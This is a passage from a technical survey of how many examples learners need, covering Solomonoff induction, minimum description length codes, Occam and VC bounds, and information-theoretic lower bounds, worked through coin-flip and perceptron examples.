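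Lattimore and Hutter prove that some learner has an average error below 1/2 when Solomonoff's prior replaces equal weights. They call this result "extremely weak", and its proof uses only one regularity, the rule that labels everything 1. Their second theorem bounds the error of a learner that picks the simplest rule consistent with m randomly chosen examples from a much larger set of inputs. The learner's share of errors on the other inputs is at most about 2K/m, where K is the complexity of the true rule. The full bound also adds constants to 2K. Lattimore and Hutter put each constant at around 100 to 500 bits for a natural machine, so the constants can add more to the bound than the complexity of a 100-bit rule does.

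The learner also needs varied examples. Lattimore and Hutter describe a case with 16 four-bit inputs, each labeled with its first bit. A learner that sees only the first eight inputs, all labeled 0, will probably conclude that every label is 0 and get the other eight wrong. If coin tosses decide which inputs it sees, it will very likely find the true rule. They add that the choice of machine can still matter a lot with so few inputs, but they expect this effect to disappear above 1,000 inputs for natural machines.

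### Whether simplicity does any work in the proofs

Escaping the no-free-lunch theorem requires unequal weights, but not necessarily weights that favor simple rules. Sterkenburg argues that simplicity plays no part in the proof that Solomonoff's predictor converges. The proof requires only that, for each hypothesis, the mixture gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. Hutter calls this property universality, and Sterkenburg calls it universal dominance. Any positive weights guarantee it. For example, one could number the hypotheses in an arbitrary order and give the i-th a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)). These weights sum to one, and the extra loss relative to hypothesis 1,000 would be at most 20 bits, however complicated that hypothesis was.

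Sterkenburg also shows that the link with short programs depends on how one writes the definition. Filling the machine's tape with tosses of a biased coin gives the same class of predictors, but a program's weight then no longer depends only on its length. Any prior favors "simple" hypotheses in some language, because one can always design a code that gives the most probable hypotheses the shortest names. Any working prediction program also counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's ideal if one chooses a suitable machine. Sterkenburg therefore finds little guidance in the advice to approximate the ideal, and recommends studying each learning method's particular assumptions.

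This seems right about convergence, but the number of examples depends on the weights, because the bound on extra loss is −log2 w(i) and doubling a weight lowers the bound by one bit. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* notes that raising the weight of one source probably makes predictions worse for others. It also proves, for most of the performance measures it studies, that no predictor can do at least as well as the mixture on every source and better on at least one. The theory gives no reason to prefer one set of weights to another.

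Ebtekar and colleagues offer the best reply so far. They accept that "simplicity" can stand for any preference, and replace it with accessibility. A method is accessible if a short string can identify it, given everything the learner already has. The text of *Hamlet* takes many thousands of characters to write out, but a computer with an internet connection can retrieve it with a one-line command, and someone who has memorized the play needs only its title. Their version of Solomonoff induction runs on a machine that can consult all information that existed before the data. They prove that another method can predict better only to the extent that its code contains further information about the data.

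This reply deals with the machine that prints s. The machine predicts the million coin tosses because its designer copied them into it, which nobody could have done before the tosses except by luck. Sterkenburg's point about the proofs still holds, since this proof also works by comparing weights. The reply yields a number of examples for a task only if someone can specify what information was available. On this account, a better prior contains more information about the data to come, and according to Ebtekar and colleagues, no algorithm can generate such information by itself.

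### How a richer language saves examples

Some of this information can be very general, such as the fact that one operation may apply at many places in the input. *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks* (Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne, 2022) calculates how much a learner gains from a language that can express this. It compares general programs with neural networks that use each weight only once. In both languages, the learner picks the shortest description that fits all its examples.

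Shorter descriptions save examples because there are fewer of them. If the true rule has a description of L bits, the learner never picks a longer one, which leaves fewer than 2^(L+1) candidates. A candidate that is wrong on more than a share ε of the inputs fits m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). The chance that any such candidate fits them all is therefore below 2^(L+1) × e^(−εm). This is at most δ once

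m ≥ ((L + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ ε

About 7,500 examples are enough to learn a 100-bit rule with an error of at most 1% and 99% confidence, and about 70,000 are enough for a 1,000-bit rule. Pinon and colleagues show that on some tasks no guarantee for these learners could improve on these figures by more than a fixed factor.

The main example is parity, the question of whether a string of n bits contains an odd number of ones. A program can read the string one bit at a time and flip a stored answer at every 1, so its length does not depend on n. A fixed number of examples is therefore enough, however long the strings are. A network that cannot reuse weights needs separate parts for each of the n bits. When there are few examples, a smaller network that ignores at least one bit fits them all, and the learner picks it. Changing the ignored bit always changes the correct answer but never the network's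 answer, so the network is right on exactly half of all strings. The number of examples must therefore grow almost in proportion to n.

The advantage of programs over networks can be far larger if programs may run for any length of time. Pinon and colleagues construct rules for which it grows as fast as 2ⁿ/n, but the program for such a rule must search through an enormous list of other rules before producing an output. If programs must finish within about n^c steps, a network can simulate them step by step, so the gain that follows from description lengths alone is at most on the order of n^c × (log n)². By the same kind of argument, networks have at most a constant-factor advantage over programs, because a fixed-length translator can turn any network description into a program.

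These figures do not apply to current language models, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position in a text. The comparison also leaves out the computation needed to find the shortest description.

### Priors as examples already paid for

Designers can build knowledge such as weight reuse into a learner. Otherwise the learner, or whatever produced it, must get that knowledge from earlier data. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an unlimited population inherits a function that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. The creatures are tested on one number each day, and only those whose function returns it unchanged survive. Selection then works exactly like Bayes' rule, with the first population as the prior and the survivors as the updated weights.

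If the first population contains every function equally often, only one in 19 survivors of three tests passes a fourth, the rate expected by chance. Suppose instead that one creature in 1,024 always copies its input and the rest are spread evenly over all functions. All the copiers pass each test, but only one in 19 of the others does. After three tests, 87% of the survivors are copiers, and about 88% of the survivors pass the fourth. Each test multiplies the ratio of copiers to others by 19, or 4.2 bits, so three tests are enough to overcome the copiers' initial ten-bit disadvantage.

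A creature born after the third test seems to need hardly any examples, but a count that begins at its birth leaves out the ancestral deaths that shaped its prior. Selection could only strengthen a preference that some of the first creatures already had. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the no-free-lunch theorem also applies to whole tasks: without some assumption about how tasks are related, solved tasks give no information about the next one, however many there are. They suggest that in real evolution the first preference came from chemistry, because molecules form simple circuits more readily than complicated ones.

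A language model needs pretraining data to acquire its prior, much as Feder and Urbanke's coin-predicting networks needed training sequences. Ebtekar and colleagues also describe a long shift in image recognition from hand-designed priors to learned ones. Convolutional networks, which build in little more than the reuse of weights across an image, overtook hand-designed image features, and methods with even weaker built-in structure have since largely replaced convolutional networks.

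A prior that suits one range of tasks can work poorly for another. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* finds this trade-off in its guarantees for fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of tasks. Giving the new tasks more weight in the mixture tightens the guarantee for them and weakens it for the original tasks.

The same accounting affects comparisons between people and language models. If we compare the words a child hears with the text a model is trained on, we count all of the model's examples but only some of the child's, because we omit whatever evolution had already stored in the genome.

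## Minimum description length as a version that can be calculated

Solomonoff's mixture includes every program, so no computer can calculate its predictions exactly. Minimum description length also favors short descriptions, but the user first chooses a limited family of models and a code for describing them. Jorma Rissanen introduced the principle in a 1978 paper, *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, and Peter Grünwald's 2007 book *The Minimum Description Length Principle* covers the work up to then in detail. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) updates that account and compares the main codes, which differ in how they deal with unknown parameters.

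### Code lengths and probabilities

Suppose a code gives each possible outcome its own code word, a string of bits, and no code word is the beginning of another. As with self-delimiting programs, the weights 2^(−length) sum to at most one. This is the Kraft inequality. Conversely, for any set of probabilities there is a code that uses about −log2 p bits for an outcome of probability p. For example, outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 can have the code words 0, 10 and 11. Rounding up to whole bits adds at most one bit in total if the sender encodes the whole data set at once.

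A predictor's total log loss on a data set is therefore also the length of a file from which a receiver with the same predictor could recover the data. Any predictor can be used as a compressor, and vice versa. The model that compresses the data best is also the one that would have predicted them best, one item at a time.

### Coding 100 coin flips

A sequence of 100 coin flips with 80 heads takes 100 bits to describe using a code based on a fair coin, which uses one bit per flip. A code based on a coin that lands heads 80% of the time uses 0.32 bits for each head and 2.32 for each tail, for a total of 72.2 bits. However, the receiver doesn't know the 80% figure in advance, so the description must also include the bits needed to specify it.

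A two-part code states the parameter first and then the data. If sender and receiver have agreed on eleven possible biases (0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1), naming one takes log2 11 = 3.5 bits, and the total is 75.7. With a finer list, naming a bias would take more bits and usually shorten the description of the data only slightly. The share of heads in n flips typically differs from the true bias by about 1/√n, so only about √n values are worth telling apart. Naming one of √n values takes half of log2 n bits, or 3.3 bits for 100 flips. The biased-coin model then needs 75.5 bits, 24.5 fewer than the fair-coin model. For someone who gave the two models equal weight beforehand, that difference means odds of about 23 million to one in favor of the biased coin.

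A Bayesian code averages the probability of the data over all biases, weighted by a prior, so it does not have to specify a single bias. With Jeffreys' prior, a common choice, the code length is 75.8 bits.

Normalized maximum likelihood (NML) starts with the probability of each possible sequence of coin flips under the bias that fits it best. These probabilities add up to more than one because the bias is chosen separately for each sequence. For ten flips, the sum is 4.66. NML divides each probability by this sum so that they add up to one, which makes every code word log2 4.66 = 2.2 bits longer than it would be under the sequence's best-fitting bias. For 100 flips, the extra length is 3.7 bits. No code can have a smaller worst-case extra length, because giving one sequence a higher probability would require giving some other sequence a lower one.

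In prequential coding, the sender predicts each item, encodes it using that prediction, and then learns from it. After m flips with h heads, one standard rule gives heads a probability of (h + 1/2)/(m + 1) on the next flip. The first flip takes one bit to encode. If it lands heads, the predicted probability of heads rises to 3/4, so a second head takes about 0.4 bits. The sender never transmits the bias, because the receiver can make the same estimates from the flips already decoded. The extra bits needed to learn the bias are spread over the flips, mostly the early ones. Grünwald and Roos note that this rule matches the Bayesian code with Jeffreys' prior exactly.

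| Code | 100 flips, 80 heads (bits) | 10 flips, 8 heads (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 100.0 | 10.0 |
| Best-fitting bias plus half of log2 n | 75.5 | 8.9 |
| Two-part code with eleven biases | 75.7 | 10.7 |
| Normalized maximum likelihood | 75.9 | 9.4 |
| Bayesian (Jeffreys) and prequential | 75.8 | 9.3 |

With ten flips and the same share of heads, the saving from the biased coin shrinks from 27.8 bits to 2.8, while half of log2 n falls only from 3.3 to 1.7. The rule of thumb still favors the biased coin, but only by 1.1 bits, or odds of about two to one. The two-part code with eleven biases favors the fair coin, because its list of biases is too fine for so few flips. With seven heads instead of eight, every code in the table favors the fair coin. At 100 flips the codes differ by less than half a bit, so the choice between them doesn't matter.

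The method still depends on the designer's preferences. When the sum in NML is infinite, as it is for many models of continuous data, the designer has to add what Grünwald and Roos call a luckiness function. Much like a prior, this function determines which data the learner will do well on from a small sample and which will require a much larger one, but it doesn't have to express a belief that the first kind of data is likely.

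### How many examples a description of given length needs

For a model with k adjustable parameters, all the codes above need about (k/2) log2 n bits, plus a constant, beyond the model's best fit to n examples, provided that the model satisfies certain regularity conditions. Rissanen proved that no code can do substantially better for most parameter values. The same expression can be used to estimate roughly how many examples a model needs to predict well. Going from n to n + 1 examples adds about 0.72 k/n bits, which is the extra loss on one prediction. With 1,000 parameters, the extra loss falls below 0.01 bits per prediction after about 72,000 examples.

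For rules that give yes/no labels, description length leads to a guarantee known as the Occam bound. The earlier calculation for learners that choose the shortest program was one version of it. A slightly different argument removes the need to find the shortest description. Fix a code for hypotheses before seeing the data, and let d be the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. Assign a share d × 2^(−L) of that chance to each hypothesis with an L-bit code word. By the Kraft inequality, the shares add up to at most d. As before, a hypothesis with an error above e fits m random examples with probability at most exp(−em), which is no larger than its share once

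m ≥ (L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) ÷ e

So with probability at least 1 − d, every L-bit hypothesis that fits m or more examples has an error of at most e, however the learner found it. For L = 1,000, an error of 1% and 99% confidence, m is (693.1 + 4.6)/0.01, or about 69,800 examples. The description length accounts for nearly all of these, at about 69 examples per bit. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% adds only about 920 examples.

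Noise makes the guarantee much weaker. If the hypothesis gets some of the sample wrong, Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far its true error exceeds its error on the sample. Keeping this difference below one percentage point for a 1,000-bit hypothesis takes about 3.5 million examples, 50 times as many as before.

Some learners need far fewer examples than the number given by the Occam bound. If the earlier rules that cut a line of points in two had 2³⁰ possible cuts instead of 1,024, naming a cut would take 30 bits, and the bound would give about 2,500 random examples for 1% error with 99% confidence. About 530 are enough, however many possible cuts there are, because the learner only needs an example close to the true cut on each side. The chance of missing one doesn't depend on how finely the line is divided.

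### The cost of committing to one description

The Occam bound allows a learner to settle on a single hypothesis, whereas Solomonoff's learner predicts with a weighted mixture of all of them. Poland and Hutter (2004), in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, compared the two approaches on sequences whose true source is one of the hypotheses. If the source has prior weight w, the mixture's total expected squared error is at most ln(1/w), while the bound for MDL is 1/w + ln(1/w). For a source with a ten-bit description, the limit is 7 for the mixture and 1,031 for MDL. For a 1,000-bit description, the mixture's limit is 693 and MDL's is a number with 302 digits.

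A simple example shows that the larger bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor. Suppose there are 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses. One predicts ones forever, and each of the others predicts a change to zeros at a different point in the first 1,023 symbols. The true sequence is all ones. Poland and Hutter's MDL predictor compares the best description of the sequence continued by a 0 with the best description of it continued by a 1. At each of the first 1,023 steps, exactly one hypothesis that fits the sequence so far predicts a 0, and its description is as short as that of any hypothesis predicting a 1. The predictor therefore gives each symbol a probability of 1/2, even when almost all the remaining hypotheses predict a 1, and its squared errors add up to about 512. The mixture includes all the remaining hypotheses, so it gives a 0 at the first step a probability of only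 1/1,024, and its squared errors add up to about 1.3.

A simpler kind of MDL learner picks one surviving hypothesis and uses its prediction. If it breaks every tie the wrong way, it makes 1,023 mistakes here, while a learner that predicts the more likely symbol under the mixture makes at most one.

This simpler kind is more common in practice. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, describe it as "omnipresent in machine learning". Training a neural network with a suitable penalty against overfitting is roughly a search for one best description, and the trained network then makes all the predictions. Kim and colleagues got a gain by averaging several networks, which is consistent with the advantage of mixtures, although a handful of networks is far from a full Bayesian mixture.

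The gap can be exponential even for coins. In *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* (2006), Poland and Hutter consider a fair coin when the other candidates have biases of 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, each half as far from 0.5 as the one before. With 2²⁰ equally weighted candidates, each with a 20-bit description, MDL's squared errors in the probability of heads add up to at least 12,000, compared with less than 7 for the mixture. A candidate at distance x from 0.5 can fit better than the true bias for around 1/x² flips, and each of those flips adds x² to the total, so every false candidate adds a similar amount however close to fair it is.

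But this total grows very slowly. Poland and Hutter also show that the expected squared error at flip n is on the order of K/n, where K is the length of the true coin's description. With K = 20, the total after a trillion flips is only in the hundreds. Committing to one description therefore does little harm when the goal is to learn a coin's bias to a given accuracy. The sequences that might change to zeros are a worse case, because the errors there start at the first symbol and continue at the same rate.

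MDL's total error is also small under some conditions. One is that candidates close to the truth have long descriptions, so that a coin with a bias within 2^(−k) of the true one takes roughly k bits to describe. This holds if the candidates are binary fractions and each takes at least as many bits to describe as it has digits. The total error is then at most a constant times K, and in simulations it was no more than about K/2. Another is that there are only a few candidates, as in a test between a few hypotheses. The total error is then at most a constant times the number of candidates plus K.

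### Description length of neural networks

A neural network has so many parameters that a simple code for them makes the Occam bound useless. One million weights at 32 bits each take 32 million bits, and the bound would require about 2.2 billion examples for an error of 1%. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, measured how short the description becomes with better codes. In their setup, the sender and receiver have the same images, and the sender transmits the labels. They used MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small color pictures in ten classes.

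| Code for the labels | MNIST (thousands of bits) | CIFAR-10 (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| No model, ten equally likely labels | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Variational | 22 to 24 | 89 |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 45.3 |

A variational code approximates the Bayesian one. It specifies each weight only as precisely as the data require, which takes fewer bits than sending exact values. The prequential code was much shorter still. Blier and Ollivier trained a network on the labels sent so far, used it to encode the next block, and then retrained it on the larger set. Under the standard theory, the Bayesian and prequential codes have nearly the same length for regular models, but deep networks don't meet its assumptions. The gap between the variational and prequential codes may come from this or from a poor variational approximation. Blier and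 Ollivier left the explanation open.

Networks can fit random labels perfectly, but such labels, like patternless truth tables, almost never have a much shorter description. The small figure for MNIST therefore indicates that the network found real regularities rather than just memorizing the labels. That figure excludes the training program and the network's design, which the sender and receiver must both know beforehand. Blier and Ollivier got a shorter code from one CIFAR-10 network when they added altered copies of the training images and a technique that stabilizes training.

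A prequential code length can also measure sample efficiency. It is the total area under the curve of a learner's loss on each new example, plotted against the number of examples seen so far. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) explains that the part of this area above the curve's final level estimates how much information the trained model contains. For the 100 coin flips, this part is about 3.7 bits, the extra code length from having to learn the coin's bias. If two learners end at the same loss, the one that gets there with fewer examples has the smaller area.

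*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same estimate because it needs only the loss curve of an ordinary training run, but warns that the estimate is not rigorous. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) has since proved one version of the idea, that prequential regret is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights, in a code based on how likely the training algorithm was to produce them. This length therefore depends on both the data and the learner. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) likewise defines a data set's information content relative to a learning algorithm. A short code length is evidence that a particular learner extracts a lot from few examples, but a long one doesn't rule out that another learner would do better.

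These measurements apply to networks trained in the usual way. A network can also be trained to minimize its description length directly, but this requires a code that can exploit any regularity in the weights. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) proves that such codes exist for transformers. The proof constructs a transformer that simulates a universal machine, with the machine's program stored in a series of learned symbols placed before the input. More layers let the program run for longer, and more symbols give it more memory. The code uses about as many bits to describe the weights as the program contains. As the limits on time and memory grow, the shortest total description comes within a constant of the best that any two-part code could achieve. The constant depends on the choice of machine, as in the invariance theorem, and becomes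 negligible only for sufficiently complex data.

To get a description length that ordinary training methods can optimize, Shaw and colleagues used a code that needs fewer bits for weights when they cluster around a few shared values. They tested it on parity, the odd-or-even task that Pinon and colleagues analyzed.

| Starting weights | Training goal | Bits for the weights | Accuracy on training strings | Accuracy on longer strings |
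|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fit the labels | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Short description | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Short description | 870 | 100% | 100% |

All three networks fit the training data, but only the one built by hand works on longer strings. The Occam bound couldn't have guaranteed this, since it covers only new cases from the same source as the examples. The hand-built network's description is about 3,000 times shorter, so it scores far better on the training objective than the solution that training found, and the failure lies in the search. To find the cause, Shaw and colleagues studied a simpler network that only had to copy its input. They found that the shared values tended to merge into a single broad cluster during training, whereas the hand-built solution used several narrow ones.

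## Lower bounds that hold for every learner

The hand-built parity network got its rule from its designers, so it had nothing to learn from examples. Likewise, for any single target, there is a learner that outputs the correct rule without looking at any data. No theorem can therefore show that every learner needs examples to learn one particular target, such as parity or French grammar.

A lower bound has to cover either a class of tasks, where it limits worst-case performance, or a distribution over tasks, where it limits average performance. In the example with 1,024 places to cut a line, a learner with one cut built in is right without examples on one task and wrong on the other 1,023. If all the cuts are equally likely, it succeeds about once in a thousand tries. A learner's worst case is never better than its average, so a limit on average performance also limits worst-case performance.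 Most worst-case proofs use this by choosing a convenient distribution over tasks and showing that even the best learner does badly on average.

### Why no learner beats the Bayesian mixture on average

Suppose that tasks really do come from a known prior, and that after some data the mixture gives heads a probability of 0.7. Among all the cases in which a task from this prior produces these data, heads then comes next in 70%. A learner that gives heads a probability of q has an expected loss of

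−0.7 log2 q − 0.3 log2(1 − q)

The expected loss is smallest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.881 bits. A more confident learner that predicts 0.9 loses 1.103 bits on average. The mixture's prediction also has the lowest expected loss after every possible history, so no learner has a lower expected total loss than the mixture, regardless of its method or how much it computes. For other kinds of loss, the best learner gives the answer with the lowest expected loss under the updated weights. To minimize mistakes it predicts the more likely label, and to minimize squared error it predicts the average.

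The mixture's expected regret also has a simple formula. Let p(x|t) be the probability of the data x under task t, and m(x) the probability that the mixture gives them. Averaging over tasks from the prior and over the data that each task produces gives

expected total regret = average of log2 (p(x|t) ÷ m(x)) = mutual information between task and data

The second equality is the definition of mutual information. *Information-theoretic Analysis of Test Data Sensitivity in Uncertainty* (2023) derives the same result in another form, where the expected total loss is this mutual information plus the randomness that would remain if the learner knew the task.

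Mutual information is therefore a lower bound on the expected regret of every learner, and the Bayes-optimal learner attains it. For the 1,024 cuts, the bound reaches ten bits once the data identify the rule. For Feder and Urbanke's coins, the bound cannot exceed one bit because the bias is either 0.2 or 0.8. On the same coins, a mixture that spreads its weight evenly over all biases has a regret of about 3.3 bits after 256 flips. The difference of about 2.3 bits is the gap that Feder and Urbanke measured between their two networks.

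The regret on a single prediction is the information about the task that the next observation adds to the earlier ones. When the examples are independent draws from one task, this amount never rises on average, because later examples partly repeat what earlier ones revealed. If the prior leaves 1,000 bits of uncertainty about the task, the Bayes-optimal learner's expected regret on the 100,000th prediction is at most 0.01 bits.

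All of this depends on the prior being right. If the cuts come from only 16 of the 1,024 places, a learner that weights those 16 equally has a total regret of four bits, while one that weights all 1,024 equally still has ten. So the ten-bit lower bound no longer applies once a learner knows more about which tasks are likely.

### From the average task to the worst one

The capacity is the largest value the mutual information can take under any prior. The term comes from the study of noisy channels. Here the task is the message and the data are the noisy signal received. Under mild technical conditions, the redundancy-capacity theorem shows that the capacity equals the smallest worst-case expected regret that any learner can guarantee.

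As already shown, every learner's worst-case regret is at least its average regret under any prior, and that average is at least the mutual information for that prior. The mixture whose prior maximizes the mutual information achieves the largest of these lower bounds. It has the same regret on every task to which its prior gives weight, and no more on any other, so its worst-case regret equals its average, which is the maximum mutual information.

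For example, a learner might have to predict one flip of a coin that lands heads with probability either 0.2 or 0.8. If it predicts 0.5, it loses one bit, while someone who knew the coin's probability would expect to lose 0.722 bits. The learner's regret is therefore 0.278 bits on either coin, and any other prediction would raise the regret on one of them. This minimum worst-case regret equals the capacity of a channel that flips 20% of its bits, and it rises toward one bit with more flips of the coin. Randomizing the prediction doesn't lower the worst-case expected regret either, and *Sharp Minimax Regret for Infinite-Memory Logistic Prediction* (2026) proves this for the predictors it studies.

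Rissanen's lower bound covers models with k adjustable real-valued parameters, when n examples determine each one to within about 1/√n, as they do for a coin's bias. Rissanen proved in the 1980s that the expected regret of any predictor is then at least about

(k/2) log2 n

except on a set of parameter values whose volume shrinks to zero as n grows. For 1,000 parameters and a million examples, this is about 9,970 bits, or 0.01 bits per example.

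The exception is necessary because a learner can have the answer built in. A mixture that puts half its weight on a fair coin never has more than one bit of regret on a fair coin. Similarly, the regret of Solomonoff's predictor on each computable bias stays below a fixed number of bits. This is consistent with Rissanen's theorem because the computable biases are countable, so they have measure zero among the numbers between 0 and 1. The bounded regret also becomes an advantage only after a very long time. For a bias with a 50-bit description, half of log2 n exceeds 50 only after about 10³⁰ flips.

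The formula also gives only the leading term for fixed k and large n. For compressing T symbols from an alphabet of size m, *Logistic Regression Regret* (2020) cites earlier results showing that a regret of (m/2) log(T/m) is achievable. With m = 1,000 and T = 1,000,000, this is about 4,980 bits, half the earlier figure. The simple formula is therefore unreliable for models with about as many parameters as examples.

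Parameters also differ in how much they add to the regret. *Sharp Minimax Regret for Infinite-Memory Logistic Prediction* considers a predictor that may use the entire past. It has a separate coefficient for each distance back in time, and each coefficient has a size limit. Up to constant factors, the minimax regret is a sum of terms log(1 + s), one for each coefficient, where s is roughly the number of predictions the coefficient affects times the square of its size limit. In natural logarithms, a coefficient with s equal to a million adds about 14 to the sum, and one with s equal to 0.001 adds about 0.001. A model with infinitely many parameters can therefore have low minimax regret if nearly all of them must be tiny. The upper bound comes from a Bayesian mixture with a bell-shaped prior on each coefficient.

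### From bits to numbers of examples

Bounds on total regret don't directly say how many examples a learner needs, as the rules with a single "yes" showed. Fano's inequality makes the connection when the goal is to name the true rule. If there are M equally likely rules and the data carry I bits of information about which one is true, every learner satisfies

chance of naming the wrong rule ≥ 1 − (I + 1) ÷ log2 M

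To see why, let p be the probability that the learner's answer is wrong. The data leave an average of log2 M − I bits of uncertainty about the rule. Given the learner's answer, it takes at most one more bit to learn whether it is right and, if it is wrong, at most log2 M bits to identify the rule. That is at most 1 + p log2 M bits on average, so log2 M − I ≤ 1 + p log2 M, and rearranging gives the inequality.

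Suppose the learner asks about the 1,024 cuts, but a random 11% of the answers are false. Each answer then gives at most half a bit of information. The learner needs at least eight bits to be right 90% of the time, so it needs at least 16 answers, whatever questions it asks. The inequality is slightly loose, because with no false answers it gives a minimum of only eight questions, whereas counting the possible answers in the earlier example shows that ten are necessary.

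The number of observations a learner needs grows quickly with heavier noise. If each of 100 coins lands heads either 49% or 51% of the time, with all combinations equally likely, one flip gives at most 0.00029 bits of information about the biases. To name all 100 biases correctly with 90% probability, a learner needs 89 bits, which takes at least 308,000 flips, or about 3,100 per coin. This bound holds however the learner chooses which coin to flip next.

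Often the learner only has to predict labels well, not identify the rule. For yes/no labels, the standard bound then uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. *The optimal information complexity of VC Learning* (Hanneke and Wang, 2026) defines it as the largest number d of points that the rules in a class can label in all 2^d ways. The cuts on a line have a VC dimension of 1, however many there are. Any one point can have either label, but no cut labels the left of two points "yes" and the right one "no". This is why about 530 random examples were enough for 2³⁰ possible cuts. The class of rules that label a single point "yes" also has a VC dimension of 1. Finding the rule can take 1,023 answers, but predicting well is easy, because a learner that answers "no" on every point whose label it hasn't seen is wrong on at most one point.

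The lower bound has a short proof. Take d points that the class can label in every way, and choose their labels by tossing a coin. Let one point turn up almost always and each of the other d − 1 with probability 1/n. After n random examples, each of these rare points is still unseen with a probability of about 0.37. Nothing in the data bears on its label, so any learner gets it wrong half the time. The expected error is therefore at least

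½ × 0.37 × (d − 1)/n, or about 0.18 (d − 1)/n

For d = 1,000, reducing the expected error to 1% takes at least about 18,400 examples. If the class consists of all labelings of 1,000 points, each rule has a 1,000-bit description, and the Occam bound guarantees an error of at most 1% with 99% confidence after 69,800 examples. The two figures use slightly different measures of success, but together they imply that no learner can reduce the 69,800 examples by a factor of four in the worst case.

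According to Hanneke and Wang, the best achievable expected error is of order d/n for every class that contains a rule fitting the data perfectly. So for large d the lower bound is correct up to a constant factor. A learner that picks any rule consistent with its examples can do worse than this on some classes. Hanneke and Wang split the examples into five parts, train a learner on each, and take a majority vote. They prove that the errors of this vote contain only on the order of d bits of information about which examples it was trained on, which is enough to give the optimal rate. The constants are very large (one is 1,920), so the result shows how the error scales but doesn't give a useful estimate for a particular data set.

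The worst case in the VC bound is a very unnatural task. A network design that can fit every yes/no labeling of 60,000 images has a VC dimension of at least 60,000, so on some distribution it needs about 1.1 million examples to reach an error of 1%. Yet ordinary networks misclassify well under 1% of MNIST's digits after training on 60,000 images. These results don't conflict, because the bound is for the worst distribution and the labels of real digits are far from random.

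### Perceptrons with a known prior

For some neural networks, researchers can calculate the whole learning curve of the Bayes-optimal learner in the teacher-student setting. A teacher network with random weights labels random inputs, and a student learns from these examples to predict the teacher's labels on new inputs. The student is given the teacher's architecture and the distribution of its weights, but not the weights themselves. As with Feder and Urbanke's coins, the prior is known exactly, so no learner can have a lower average error than the calculated curve.

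The simplest example is the binary perceptron, in which each weight is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each label gives only the sign of the weighted sum of the inputs. Every weight holds one bit and every label carries at most one, so perfect prediction requires at least one example per weight.

Decades ago, physicists used a method without a rigorous proof to predict that the true figure is about 1.249 examples per weight. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) proved the formulas behind this prediction for very large networks in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*. At that number of examples, the ideal learner's error drops suddenly to zero, and the labels have supplied one bit per weight in total, an average of 0.80 bits per label. The average is below one bit because the learner can already partly predict the labels.

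The ideal learner would have to consider every combination of weights, which is impossible for a large network. Barbier and colleagues compare it with generalized approximate message passing (GAMP), a fast algorithm that keeps an estimate and an uncertainty for every weight and repeatedly adjusts them all to fit the examples. GAMP needs about 1.493 examples per weight to predict perfectly. For a perceptron with 10,000 weights, that is about 14,930 examples, 20% more than the 12,490 the ideal learner needs. Outside the range between those two numbers, GAMP predicts as well as the ideal learner. No known efficient algorithm predicts perfectly within the range, and Barbier and colleagues tend to think none exists.

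The gap can be much larger or disappear, depending on the weights and on what the teacher reports. In the table, "size" means the absolute value of the teacher's weighted sum.

| Teacher's weights | What the label reports | Examples per weight, ideal learner | Examples per weight, GAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 | Sign of the sum | 1.249 | 1.493 |
| +1 or −1 | Whether the size exceeds a threshold | 1 | 1.566 |
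| Bell-shaped distribution | Exact size of the sum | 1 | 1.128 |
| 1% bell-shaped, the rest zero | Exact size of the sum | 0.01 | At least 0.5 |

In the second row, the threshold makes both labels equally common. The ideal learner does no better than chance until it has one example per weight, and then it predicts perfectly. Before that point it can't predict any label, so each label supplies a full bit, and the learner needs exactly the minimum number of examples set by the bit count. Barbier and colleagues also trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers on this task. It learned the rule only approximately, even with far more examples and many more training steps than GAMP used.

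The gap is largest in the last row, where only one weight in a hundred is nonzero and an ideal learner needs correspondingly few examples. Without the signs, GAMP does no better than random guessing until it has one example for every two weights, so it needs at least 50 times as many as the ideal learner. If the labels include the sign, the number of examples GAMP needs falls toward zero as the share of nonzero weights shrinks.

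When the label is the sign of the sum and the nonzero weights come from a bell-shaped distribution, GAMP is optimal at every number of examples, and logistic regression, a standard method, comes very close. The ideal learner and GAMP can also differ in which data are useful to them. When the label is the sum itself if positive and zero if negative, the zeros don't reduce the number of examples that the ideal learner needs, but they do help GAMP.

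### Multi-layer teachers

A deep network has many more weights than a perceptron of the same width, and a small data set constrains most of them only weakly. Camilli, Tieplova and colleagues (2025) proved in *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models* that when the number of examples grows only in proportion to the network's width, the lowest achievable error on a deep random teacher is the same as on a teacher with no hidden layers and some added noise. In effect, the nonlinear part of the deep teacher is indistinguishable from random noise, even to a learner with unlimited computing power. The proof removes the layers one at a time and adds a little noise for each. It requires certain smooth, symmetric activation functions (the functions that each unit applies to its input). It holds as long as the number of examples grows more slowly than the width to the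 power of 3/2. For a width of 1,000, that power is about 32,000, compared with a million weights in a single layer.

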